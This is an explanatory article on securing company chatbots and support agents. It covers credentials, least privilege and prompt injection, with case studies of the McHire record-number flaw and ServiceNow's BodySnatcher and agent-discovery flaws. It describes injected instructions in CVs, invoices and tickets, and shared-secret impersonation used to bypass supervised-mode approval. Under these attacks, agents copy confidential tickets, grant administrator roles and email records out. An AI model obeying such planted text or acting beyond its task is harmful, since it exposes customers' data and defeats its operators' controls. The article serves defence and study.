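# Securing company chatbots and support agents: credentials, permissions, outbound access and prompt injection

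## How a company chatbot gets its access, and how that access can be abused

Many companies put a narrow-purpose chatbot on their website or inside their support system to do one job, such as answering support requests, screening job applicants or handling sales enquiries. The chatbot usually runs on a large language model, which is software that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model can explain a returns policy on its own, but it cannot find a parcel unless the company connects it to customer records, email or cloud accounts. A model connected to tools, which are software functions that let it read data or take actions, is a tool-using agent.

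Each connection needs a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, key or token. A credential may give far more access than the task requires, so one used to look up a single customer's order may well give access to every customer's. Following one request from start to finish shows how this happens.

### One question, start to finish

Suppose a customer of an online shop types "where is my order?" The shop's software sends the model the message and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and inputs. One tool looks up an order by its number. The model selects that tool and outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and the order number, but it doesn't run the lookup itself. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, "the model never runs anything on its own."

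The shop's own code then reads the request, connects to the order database, presents a credential and runs the query. The database checks the credential and returns the record, which shows that the order shipped on Tuesday and is due on Friday. The code adds the record to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes the reply that the customer sees. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps, and its example tools include account lookups and refunds. The loop can repeat several times before the model produces an answer.

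The credential stays with the code throughout. As Anthropic explains, the model receives only the tool's description and the result, so nobody can get the database password out of the model in a properly built chatbot. But an attacker doesn't need the password, because the code will use the shop's credential to carry out whatever the model requests, unless something in the code or the database blocks it.

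If the model fills in the order number, it takes the number from the conversation, which the customer partly writes. A customer who types a stranger's order number may therefore get that stranger's address. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values the code already has. Its example is a refund tool that takes no order number because the code supplies it from an earlier menu choice. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security because a customer can't persuade the model to change a value the model doesn't supply.

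### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization decides what they may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 works, separates the two because they fail in different ways. For example, an agent can hold a valid token and still have no right to what it requests. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts identification before both, meaning that a company's access systems should be able to tell an agent from a person.

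*Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* (Ozil, 2025) shows both steps in a support chatbot for a fictitious resort, built on Salesforce's business software. Anyone may ask the bot about activities or the weather. A guest who wants to change a booking must first give an email address and enter the code sent to it, because otherwise anybody could pose as a guest. This is authentication, which Ozil calls only half of the job. Once the code matches, the system records that the guest is verified and which customer the guest is. A filter blocks access to the booking tools until the guest is recorded as verified. This filter is a server-side check, meaning a permission check made by ordinary software outside the model, which the conversation cannot change. The booking tool then takes the customer's identity from the system's record, whatever the conversation contains, so a verified guest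 cannot make bookings in another guest's name.

### Passwords, keys, tokens and scopes

A service account is an account used by software rather than by a person, and the shop's lookup code would typically reach the database through one. Its credential may be a password or an API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request. Surapani and colleagues class such keys as bearer secrets, meaning that anyone who holds the key can use it, because the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended chatbot from a thief. Such a key commonly gives access to a whole account and works until someone revokes it.

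The risks grow when one company's software needs access to a customer's account at another company. Customers used to give the software their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that replaced this practice, lists its problems. The outside application has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The customer can cut off one application only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects.

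Under OAuth the application instead gets a token, a credential that lets it use another application on someone's behalf without having their password. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. The owner logs in to a server trusted by the photo site and approves the request, and the server issues a token to the printing service. The token has a lifetime and a scope, the set of data and actions that it permits. Often the application also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. An application with a long-lived refresh token therefore has long-lived access in practice, even if each access token expires quickly.

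OAuth has become the usual way to connect chatbots to other software. Booth and colleagues note that it is the main method of authorization in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. But its scopes are rather coarse for this purpose. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope that permits sending email does not specify to whom or about what. A limit such as "only to the customer who asked, and only about her parcel" has to be set elsewhere.

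### One powerful account, or the customer's own rights

A company can give its chatbot a single service account that can read every order. Every request then reaches the database under the same account, whichever customer is typing, so only the chatbot's instructions or a filter in its code prevent one customer from seeing another's records. Alternatively, the company can have each request carry the signed-in customer's permissions, so that the database itself blocks anything that customer isn't allowed to access.

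*Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, illustrates the difference with a chatbot shared by a sales department and a finance department. AWS argues that combining broad credentials with filtering inside the agent creates a single point of failure, because one manipulated prompt or one bug in the filter could expose the full dataset. In the design AWS prefers, the agent's own account cannot read the customer table. For each request, the agent exchanges the employee's signed login for temporary credentials, which last fifteen minutes in the example code. The access policy ties those credentials to the employee's department, so if someone manipulates the chatbot into requesting finance records for a salesperson, the request is refused. However, AWS's document-search service has no equivalent policy for the department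 filter, so that filter stays in the application's code.

Companies choose the powerful account partly for convenience. A chatbot often needs several data stores, as AWS observes elsewhere, and one broad role covers them all. Vendors support both arrangements. An agent on the business platform ServiceNow runs by default as the logged-in user, but a company can assign it a dedicated "AI user" whose fixed roles may exceed those of the person asking, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the employee who builds an agent can connect a tool with their own login. The tool then runs with that employee's rights for everyone who uses the agent, and Microsoft warns that users may retrieve information or take actions that only the builder's account permits. New connections use the end user's login by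 default, and Microsoft warns builders who change this setting, but they can still choose the riskier option unless an administrator disables it.

There are also good reasons to use the powerful account. Microsoft cautions that agents which run on a schedule or in the background stop working once an administrator stops agents from using their builder's login, because nobody is present to sign in. Visitors to a public website usually have no account in the company's database either, so the company's code has to restrict a shared account to one verified customer, as Ozil's resort does.

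An agent that runs as its user has all of the user's access, whatever the task. Glean's *Agent identity* acknowledges that this is the default for Glean's own workplace agents. A manager may be allowed to delete a thousand files, but an agent that answers questions about holidays should not have that permission. The agent's actions also look the same as the user's in the logs. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* therefore recommends giving the agent a separate identity with narrow permissions, in addition to passing on the user's identity.

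### Least privilege and the confused deputy

These recommendations follow the principle of least privilege, which means that a person or program gets only the access its present task needs. In 1974, Jerome Saltzer described this as "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job" (quoted in lecture slides by Seamons, 2017). The order chatbot needs only permission to read the status and delivery date of one customer's order. Surapani and colleagues apply the rule to the list of tools, each call, the values in the call and the data that comes back. The returned data is easy to overlook. An order record may hold a home address and payment details, and a chatbot that only reports delivery dates should receive neither.

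Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. This is hard for a general-purpose assistant, and researchers are testing ways to narrow such an agent's access while it works. It is much easier for a narrow-purpose chatbot, because the company knows the job in advance and can list the access the job requires. Granting only that access reduces the blast radius (the data and actions exposed if an attacker compromises the chatbot or its credential), but it won't prevent a break-in.

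Tight permissions matter all the more because an attacker can misuse a credential without holding it. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a story, which he called nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept a billing file, which it could write to and users could not. The lecture slides *Confused Deputy* explain that a user named the billing file as the place for the notes, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write to that file. The compiler had one authority from the user and another from the administrator, and it used the administrator's to carry out the user's request. A program tricked in this way into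 using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority is called a confused deputy.

A chatbot with a powerful service account is this kind of deputy. Surapani and colleagues describe a modern version in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but the instruction that the task was only to read is lost in the handoff. Every login along the way is genuine, and the payment system receives a valid credential and pays.

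### Why the model cannot tell an instruction from a document

Text like that in the invoice message, which makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, is called a prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker types it to the model, for instance by posing as a supervisor in the shop's chat window and asking for another customer's order. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in material the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or a form. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiting system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system can hide a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

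The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, would reserve it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and uses "jailbreaking" for tricking a model directly into saying something embarrassing. People often use "prompt injection" more loosely, and Willison worries that developers who take it to mean embarrassing output will conclude that it is the model vendor's problem, when their own customers' data is at risk.

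Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. On a badly built website, an attacker can type SQL into an ordinary field, such as surname, and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database can never treat the data as a command.

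David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced developers to expect a similar fix. A database has separate places for commands and data, but a language model predicts each token (a word or fragment of a word) from a single sequence containing the company's instructions, the customer's message and every retrieved document. Developers can mark untrusted passages, train the model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or screen incoming text for attacks. In his view, all of these try to impose a distinction that the technology does not contain, and he thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

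Partial measures have some value. Surapani and colleagues accept that training demonstrably lowers the rate at which models propose unauthorized actions. But an attacker can keep trying. Willison complains of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried twenty times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. That risk might be tolerable for a chatbot that only gives out opening hours, but hardly for one that can issue refunds.

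So David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", because its flaw, unlike the repairable one in Hardy's compiler, is part of how it works. At worst, an injection then lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the chatbot's tools, and a company has to decide whether it could accept that. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers and traced every attack on the tool layer to one cause, "principal trust inversion" (a principal is a party whose authority counts). Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution, but the diagnosis is consistent with the NCSC argument. If the weakness lies in whose authority the text ends up using, better filtering of the text doesn't change that authority.

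### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the model follows them, collecting the private data and sending it out.

An attacker needs all three to steal data. An agent that can't reach private data has nothing worth sending, and one that reads only trusted text never receives the attacker's instructions. An agent without outbound access, meaning any route by which a chatbot or its code can send data outside the company, can read private records but can't leak them. Willison reports that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking outbound access. This is harder than it sounds because the routes include web requests, links for a user to click and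 images. A program that loads an image contacts the address where the image is stored, and that address can contain stolen text.

A public support chatbot fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Its customers are strangers, so their messages are untrusted content, which the company cannot do without. The chatbot's replies go back to those same strangers, so the chat itself can carry data out. When an attacker types to the chatbot directly, two of the three conditions therefore hold from the first message. The company can remove only the access to private data, by restricting the chatbot to the verified customer's own records. Blocking other outbound routes helps against indirect injection, where the attacker is not in the conversation and needs the data sent somewhere else.

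Breaking the trifecta does not prevent harmful actions. Willison gives the example of an email that tells an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. Blocking the forwarding would not stop the deletion. Similarly, a refund chatbot with no private data and no outbound access could still pay the wrong person. Researchers who test agents therefore have reason to measure data theft and harmful actions separately, as the InjecAgent benchmark does, according to Surapani and colleagues. The defence against a bad refund is authorization, which limits what the refund tool can do regardless of who makes the request or how it is worded.

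### Login, permission, instruction, exit

An attacker can target four points between a customer asking "Where is my order?" and the chatbot replying: the login, the permission, the instruction and the exit. The login is where a person or program proves its identity. It fails when someone guesses or steals a credential, or when a company gives everybody the same one. The permission is what the credential gives access to. It fails when it allows more than the job requires, or when no software checks whose record the caller has requested. The instruction is the text that steers the model, and it fails when an outsider can write it. The exit is any route by which data can leave.

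The breaches and demonstrations of 2025 and 2026 depended on one or more of these. Only the instruction requires tricking a language model. A guessed password or a careless permission would do the same damage on a website without AI, and ordinary security remedies for both have existed for decades.

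## McDonald's hiring chatbot: a guessed password and unchecked record numbers

In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, found that they could read strangers' conversations with the chatbot that screens job applicants for McDonald's. They only had to guess a very weak password and exploit a missing permission check, neither of which involved the language model.

Paradox.ai makes the chatbot, Olivia, which works on the recruitment site McHire. According to the researchers' account, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, on Carroll's website ian.sh, 90% of McDonald's franchisees use McHire. Olivia asked the researchers for an email address, a phone number and the shifts they could work, then sent them to a personality test. Olivia can also book interviews for managers, according to McHire's listing in Apple's App Store. A McDonald's privacy notice for Swiss restaurants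 (2026) lists more data that the company may collect through the chat or application forms, including date of birth, nationality, work permit status and CVs.

### What Carroll and Curry did

The researchers began looking into Olivia after reading complaints on Reddit that it gave nonsensical answers. They applied for a job at their local McDonald's and reached the stage where they had to wait for a human reviewer. They then tried prompt injection, which failed because Olivia seemed to have only pre-set replies. The Swiss notice likewise describes a chatbot that asks predefined questions. Such a rigid chatbot gives an attacker very little to manipulate, but its rigidity did not protect the records behind it.

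They turned to the sign-in page for restaurant owners. It sent McDonald's staff to single sign-on, a central login that the employer controls, but it also had a smaller link for "Paradox team members". They followed that link and logged in with 123456 as both username and password. Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025) points out that the account had no multi-factor login, which would have required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as the password.

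The account made them administrators of a test restaurant whose only employees were Paradox staff. Paradox wrote in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that nobody had logged in to the account since 2019, and conceded that it "should have been decommissioned". Paradox had tightened its password rules in the meantime but never applied the new rules to this account.

The researchers had not yet seen anyone's personal data. To find out how applications appear to a restaurant, they applied for one of the test restaurant's vacancies and opened the application from the manager's side. Their browser fetched the application from the server by its record number, which was about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the server returned the contact details of a real McDonald's applicant.

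Each reply contained the applicant's name, email address, phone number and home address, the progress of the application, and every answer on the forms. It also contained a token that anyone could use to log in to the applicant's side of the site as that person. A manager doesn't need the applicant's login to read an application, so the server was returning an unnecessary credential as well as too much data.

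### Insecure direct object reference

The flaw in how the system handled record numbers is called an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a 2023 advisory from the Australian and US security agencies ACSC, CISA and NSA, defines an IDOR as software using an identifier, such as a record number, to fetch something without properly checking whether the requester is allowed to access it.

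Suppose two cafés, one in Leeds and one in York, share a hiring site. Dana, who manages the Leeds café, signs in with a long password and a code from her phone. When she opens an application, her browser requests record 5012, and the server checks that she is signed in and sends it. She then requests record 5011, which belongs to a man who applied in York. If the site has an IDOR flaw, the server again checks only that she is signed in, and sends her his phone number. A properly built server would also check which café the application was for and refuse the request because Dana doesn't manage that café.

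Making Dana's password forty characters long would make no difference, because she is a genuine user. The same was true of McHire, where Carroll and Curry write that anyone with an account and access to any inbox could have retrieved the records. A stronger password on the test account would have kept the two researchers out, but restaurant managers across the country could still have retrieved the records. A permission check on each record would have confined the researchers to the test restaurant even after they guessed the password.

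Kurt Knutsson, writing for Fox News, calls the faulty part of the system "unauthenticated", which would mean that it answered people who had not logged in. That would be a worse flaw than the one the researchers describe. They and Paradox both say that the researchers reached it after logging in, so their version is better supported.

IDOR flaws are old and common. The agencies' advisory cites a 2019 case in which an IDOR flaw exposed more than 800 million financial files at a US company. IDOR is a type of broken access control, which OWASP, a non-profit that collects data on software flaws, again ranks first in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). On average, 3.73% of the applications in OWASP's data had some form of broken access control.

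These flaws persist partly because they are hard to find automatically. A request for record 5011 looks the same to a scanner as a request for record 5012, and only somebody who knows the business knows that Dana should not see record 5011. The agencies warn that some scanning tools cannot detect IDOR flaws and that others need special configuration. Paradox says that none of its penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a system to find its weak points, had caught this flaw.

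### From report to fix

Carroll and Curry could not find an address for reporting security problems to Paradox, which told visitors to its security page not to worry about security, so they emailed anyone they could. According to their log, they wrote to both companies at 5:46 pm Eastern time on 30 June 2025, and McDonald's replied at 6:24 pm to ask for technical details. By 7:31 pm, the 123456 login had stopped working.

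It is less certain when Paradox patched the record flaw. Paradox says it revoked the login and patched the flaw "within a few hours", and McDonald's told Knutsson that Paradox had resolved the problem the same day. But the researchers had to ask for an update the next evening, and Paradox confirmed the fix to them at 10:18 pm on 1 July, more than 28 hours after their report. Paradox may well have applied the patch much earlier. Either way, it acted quickly, and it publicly thanked the researchers on 9 July.

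### Sixty-four million records, seven viewed

News outlets used the 64 million figure for different things. Tom's Hardware's *McDonald's McHire bot exposed personal information of 64M people* applied it to people, SecurityWeek's *McDonald's Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications* to applications, and Croft (2025), in the trade publication HR Leader, to hiring chats.

The 64 million figure comes from the record number of the researchers' test application. Computing's *McDonald's AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants' details* explains that McHire numbered its records in sequence, so a number above 64 million suggests about that many earlier records. Carroll and Curry's phrase "more than 64 million applicants" is too strong, because anyone who applies twice presumably gets two records. Carroll and Curry themselves applied twice within a few hours.

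Paradox objects that the records were chat interactions, not job applications, and that most had no link to a candidate and contained no personal information. If that is right, fewer than about 32 million records held personal details. Paradox has not published the actual figure, which could still be many millions. Five of the seven records the researchers pulled contained personal information, but seven is far too few to estimate the share of all records that did, particularly if they all came from the recent end of the sequence.

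Those seven records also explain the small numbers in the coverage. Some reports say seven, the number of records the researchers downloaded, and others say five, the number of applicants whose details they saw. Knutsson concludes from this that the incident was "serious but limited". That fairly describes what the researchers took, but not what someone less scrupulous could have taken by using a simple program to step through the record numbers. A list of people waiting to hear about a job would be very useful to a fraudster posing as a recruiter.

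Paradox says that only the researchers viewed any candidate's information, based on records showing that no other outsider had used the test account. But someone could have exploited the same flaw from another McHire account, and Paradox does not say in its statement whether it also searched those accounts' activity. Nobody has produced evidence that data was stolen before the researchers found the flaw.

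### Was it an isolated lapse?

Paradox stressed that the incident affected one client. A week later, Krebs on Security (2025) reported on passwords stolen from Paradox's own staff. At the end of June 2025, malware had infected the device of a Paradox developer in Vietnam and copied hundreds of saved passwords, most of them weak or reused. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox accounts of several large clients, including Pepsi, Lockheed Martin, Lowe's and Aramark. Similar malware had infected another Paradox employee's device in Vietnam at the end of 2024.

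The stolen data also included the developer's login for Paradox's single sign-on system. The password ended in 202506, which suggests it was only weeks old. There was also an authentication cookie, a small file that keeps a user signed in, set to expire in December 2025. A thief can sometimes use such a cookie to skip both the password and the second factor, but this one may no longer have worked, since a server can reject a cookie before it expires.

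Paradox confirmed the infection to Krebs and said it had learned of it soon afterwards. It maintained that few of the passwords were still valid and that most were on the device only because the developer had moved the contents of a password manager from an old computer. It also said it had required single sign-on with a second factor since 2020. Krebs reports no theft of customer data through any of these credentials.

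There is no sign that the McHire flaw exposed another client's records, so Paradox's narrow claim stands. The broader suggestion that the 123456 password was a one-off is less convincing. A developer who reused one short numeric password across several clients had the same habit as whoever chose 123456. The test account also still accepted a password alone five years after Paradox says it made single sign-on compulsory, so Paradox had not applied the rule to every old account.

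### Controls that match the failures

The cheapest control is to have no default or dormant accounts. A company can disable any account automatically after, say, ninety days without a login, which would have closed the test account years before anyone guessed its password. Default passwords often outlive their purpose because teams share them while they set a system up. Temi Adebambo, a security executive at Microsoft Gaming, told Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today* that consultants do this on the assumption that the customer will change the password at handover. (A secret that a supplier builds into every customer's copy of a product is riskier still, as ServiceNow's virtual agent showed.)

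Administrators, including the supplier's staff, also need multi-factor login. CISA's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with the FBI, lists default passwords and missing multi-factor login as bad practices, SecurityWeek reported. The guidance is non-binding and addresses makers of software for critical infrastructure, but both points apply equally to a hiring site.

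Neither control would have stopped a restaurant manager from looking up another restaurant's records. To prevent that, the server has to check on every request that the user is allowed to see the record, and ACSC, CISA and NSA recommend refusing access by default. They also advise replacing guessable record numbers with long random ones, but caution developers not to rely on these for security. A random number can still leak through a forwarded link or a log file. To test the check, a company can create two users at different restaurants and have each request the other's records. The agencies also suggest alerts for tampering, and an account that requests thousands of consecutive records should trigger one.

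Test accounts should be on a separate system with invented applicants. McHire's test restaurant was on the live system, and its applications shared a single number sequence with real ones. On a separate system, the researchers would have found the same flaw but retrieved only invented applicants' records.

Keeping applications for less time limits the damage when other defenses fail. McDonald's McHire privacy statement for US applicants (2020) sets no fixed period for deletion and doesn't cover people who apply to franchisees, which follow their own practices. In Switzerland, McDonald's now deletes or anonymizes unsuccessful and inactive applications after three months. American employers can't do the same, because a federal rule, *Preservation of records made or kept* (1972), requires them to keep application forms for at least a year, and for longer if someone files a discrimination charge.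 But the rule doesn't stop them from moving closed applications to an archive that the chatbot and the restaurant accounts cannot query.

McDonald's called the flaw "unacceptable" and blamed its supplier, Paradox, which accepted responsibility. Tony Smales, a technology consultant who spoke to Communications of the ACM, agrees that Paradox was responsible for managing the account because it was outside McDonald's single sign-on, but argues that McDonald's should have demanded proof before launch that no default passwords remained. Asking for certificates would not have been enough. Paradox announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits for two well-known security standards, but it told Krebs that it did not hold contractors to its internal standards at the time of those audits. A customer would learn more from the results of the two-user test and a list of every account that can bypass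 its single sign-on, with the date each was last used.

The customer also needs to repeat these questions. Paradox promised a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Knutsson wrote that the company had launched one, but Communications of the ACM later reported that it had not appeared. Workday (2025), a maker of personnel software, completed its purchase of Paradox on 1 October 2025, which would have included any forgotten accounts.

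## ServiceNow's virtual agent: a secret shared by all customers

In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, reported that a stranger could give orders to a company's ServiceNow agents in an employee's name. The stranger needed only the employee's email address and a secret credential. ServiceNow had put the same secret in every customer's copy of the software, so it worked at any company where the faulty component was active, however good that company's own passwords were, whereas the guessed password at McHire opened one forgotten account at one supplier.

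### What the chatbot does and how Slack connects to it

Large organizations use ServiceNow's platform to handle internal requests, such as repairing a laptop or unlocking an account. Employees can type these requests to its chatbot, Virtual Agent. AppOmni explains that Virtual Agent identifies what the user wants and then runs a "topic", a workflow that a developer has written for one task, such as filing a ticket. Virtual Agent cannot go beyond the steps in that workflow.

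The newer Now Assist agents use tools, which makes them more flexible, and software called the orchestrator passes work between them. ServiceNow's *Explore Now Assist AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a forgotten password. One agent interprets the request, a second verifies the account details, a third runs a security check, and a fourth resets the password and notifies the employee.

Employees often use the virtual agent from Slack or Microsoft Teams without opening ServiceNow. Suppose Maria, who administers ServiceNow at an insurance company, types in Slack that her laptop won't start. ServiceNow has to verify that the message came from the company's Slack and that Maria wrote it.

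For the first, ServiceNow keeps a settings record, called a provider, for each outside chat service. The provider often holds a static credential, which the chat service's software must send with every message. For the second, ServiceNow must link Maria's Slack account to her ServiceNow account. Under manual linking, which ServiceNow documents for Teams, the employee clicks a button and logs in to ServiceNow. A company can instead turn on automatic linking. The chatbot then compares the email addresses on the two accounts and, if they match, treats the employee as logged in without asking for anything more, according to ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* (2026).

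Automatic linking can be reasonable because the email address comes from a system that the company trusts. Slack has already signed Maria in, and the standard integration ties one Slack workspace to one customer's installation (ServiceNow, 2026). But if outsiders can send messages through the same connection, the address doesn't prove that a message came from Maria, because they can find it on her business card.

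### From an email address to an administrator's account

AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher. It began when ServiceNow added new providers to let outside AI agents call ServiceNow's own agents. These providers all used the same static credential in every customer's installation. Anyone with the credential could send messages to the chatbot of any company where the providers were active, though the credential alone did not give access to records, because ServiceNow still treated the caller as an unidentified outsider. Maria's company could not protect itself by guarding its copy of the credential, because every other customer had a copy too.

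The new providers also linked users automatically, without a second proof of identity. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes the normal procedure in a guide from the same month. Once ServiceNow verifies the provider's credential, it links the user by the email address in the request. So if a stranger sent the shared secret with Maria's email address, ServiceNow treated them as Maria for the rest of the conversation.

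Costello considered the risk fairly small up to this point. An impostor could message the company's support staff as Maria and ask them to create an account for an invented contractor, but could not read the replies, which ServiceNow sends to a web address fixed in advance.

The agents made the problem much worse. ServiceNow had an internal topic for starting AI agents, and Costello found that a caller could select it through the same connection. An agent could run even in a channel where the company had not deployed it, as long as it was switched on and the user had permission to run it. People who knew the platform generally believed this was impossible. Once started, the agent worked with the impersonated user's rights, as ServiceNow's agents do by default.

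ServiceNow shipped the application with an example agent called Record Management, which could create records in any table, including those that store user accounts and role assignments. Costello impersonated an administrator and had the agent create a new account and give it the administrator role. He then reset the account's password through the ordinary "Forgot Password?" page and logged in with full access to the platform.

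The agent asked for approval before each of the two changes, because its tool ran in supervised mode, which requires a person to approve sensitive actions. But these requests went to the user in the conversation, who was the attacker. Costello could not see them, so he waited a few seconds each time and then sent his approval.

None of this required prompt injection. The agent received an ordinary request from someone the platform had already identified as an administrator, so even a model that resisted every injection would have carried it out.

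### Why single sign-on and multi-factor login did not help

Single sign-on and multi-factor login protect ServiceNow's sign-in page, which Costello's requests bypassed. ServiceNow accepted the email match in place of a login, so Maria's phone never received a code to approve.

Costello argues that compulsory single sign-on would not have stopped the last step, when he logged in to the new account with a password. An attacker could first tell the agent to enable password logins, or have it create a new connection to the data that requires no login. Costello does not report testing either route, but an administrator can make both kinds of change, and by then the agent had an administrator's rights.

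### Severity, fix and evidence of misuse

MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gives it a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score is high because an attacker can exploit the flaw without an account or any action by the victim. ServiceNow wrote the entry and set the score itself, and NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the US government's version, lists no separate assessment.

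| Product | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API, the connection for outside chat services | up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

These ranges come from AppOmni. The MITRE entry starts the first range slightly later, at 5.0.26, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026) lists all versions before the fixed ones as affected. All three sources give the same fixed versions, which are what an administrator needs.

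AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow updated most of the installations it hosted on 30 October, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. ServiceNow replaced the providers' credentials and removed the Record Management agent. Customers who run the software themselves received patches. AppOmni says ServiceNow also emailed customers about the flaw on 30 October, but the public advisory and the CVE entry came only on 12 January 2026. Self-hosted customers therefore had more than ten weeks to install the patch before attackers could read about the flaw.

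No source reports a real attack. ServiceNow wrote in its advisory, which Red Hot Cyber quotes, that it was "not aware of any instances of this issue being exploited" against customers. CISA recorded exploitation as "none" in the CVE entry on 14 January.

Even so, an attack would have been easy to miss. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* (2025) says that running agents as the logged-in user helps accountability, because administrators can look up who approved an action. But after an impersonation, the log would name Maria. In TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't*, Costello says the conversation logs do not show whether someone spoofed the user. He suggests checking the transaction logs for an administrator acting from an unfamiliar internet address, and looking for new accounts with outside email addresses. A company that ran an affected version before the fix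 can still make both checks if it has kept the logs.

AppOmni, which sells software for monitoring ServiceNow agents, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. ServiceNow wrote in the CVE entry that an outsider could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The two accounts are compatible, because an attacker impersonating an administrator could create other administrators. But an attacker who knew only a junior clerk's address would have had only that clerk's rights. Costello's remark to TechInformed that "all customers were at risk" also goes too far, since the attack he demonstrated required an affected version of the Now Assist application.

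In the CVE entry, ServiceNow classified the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which fits the overpowered agent, but mentioned neither the shared secret nor the email match. Someone who read only the entry would not know to check their own company's integrations for those two mistakes.

### Agents that can call on other agents

Costello had already published a separate finding about agent discovery, the Now Assist feature that lets one agent find another and hand it work. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025) covered the finding in November.

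In its report on that research, AppOmni lists three conditions for discovery, all of which the default settings met. The language model has to support it, as both models available at the time did. The agents have to be on the same team, and ServiceNow automatically put all agents deployed to the same chatbot on one team. Each agent has to be marked as discoverable, which happened when a company published it.

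Costello tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One agent read and categorized support tickets, and the other was Record Management. He created an ordinary user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's, and filed a ticket as that user with instructions hidden in the description. When the administrator asked the first agent to categorize the ticket, it read the instructions and called on the second agent, which copied the text of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket. Both agents were running with the administrator's rights, so the platform's permission checks did not stop them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role and emailed the contents of records to an outside address.

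ServiceNow replied that the behavior was intended and revised its documentation to explain the settings. Costello also described it to The Hacker News as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". AppOmni says that, besides discovery, the attack requires the agents' tools to run without human approval, which is a separate setting.

Approval would have helped more here than against BodySnatcher, because the request would have gone to the real administrator. The administrator had asked for one ticket to be categorized and could have wondered why an agent wanted to copy text from another. AppOmni therefore recommends supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email. It also recommends splitting agents into small teams, so that an agent that only reads tickets cannot call on one that edits them.

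### Breaking the chain

**Each installation should have its own secret.** The software should generate a new random credential whenever a customer installs it, and the customer should be able to replace it. AppOmni says that ServiceNow "rotated" the shared credentials but does not say whether each customer now has a different one. If they all received the same new secret, the problem would return as soon as someone leaked it. Customers should ask ServiceNow whether their credential is unique. A customer with two separately created installations can also check that a credential from the first fails on the second.

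A unique secret can still leak, so linking accounts should also require proof of identity. AppOmni argues that multi-factor login at this stage would have stopped the impersonation even after the secret was known. ServiceNow customers can require it for any provider, but the setting works only if the script that links the accounts also performs the check. An administrator should test this by trying to link to a consenting colleague's account using only the colleague's email address.

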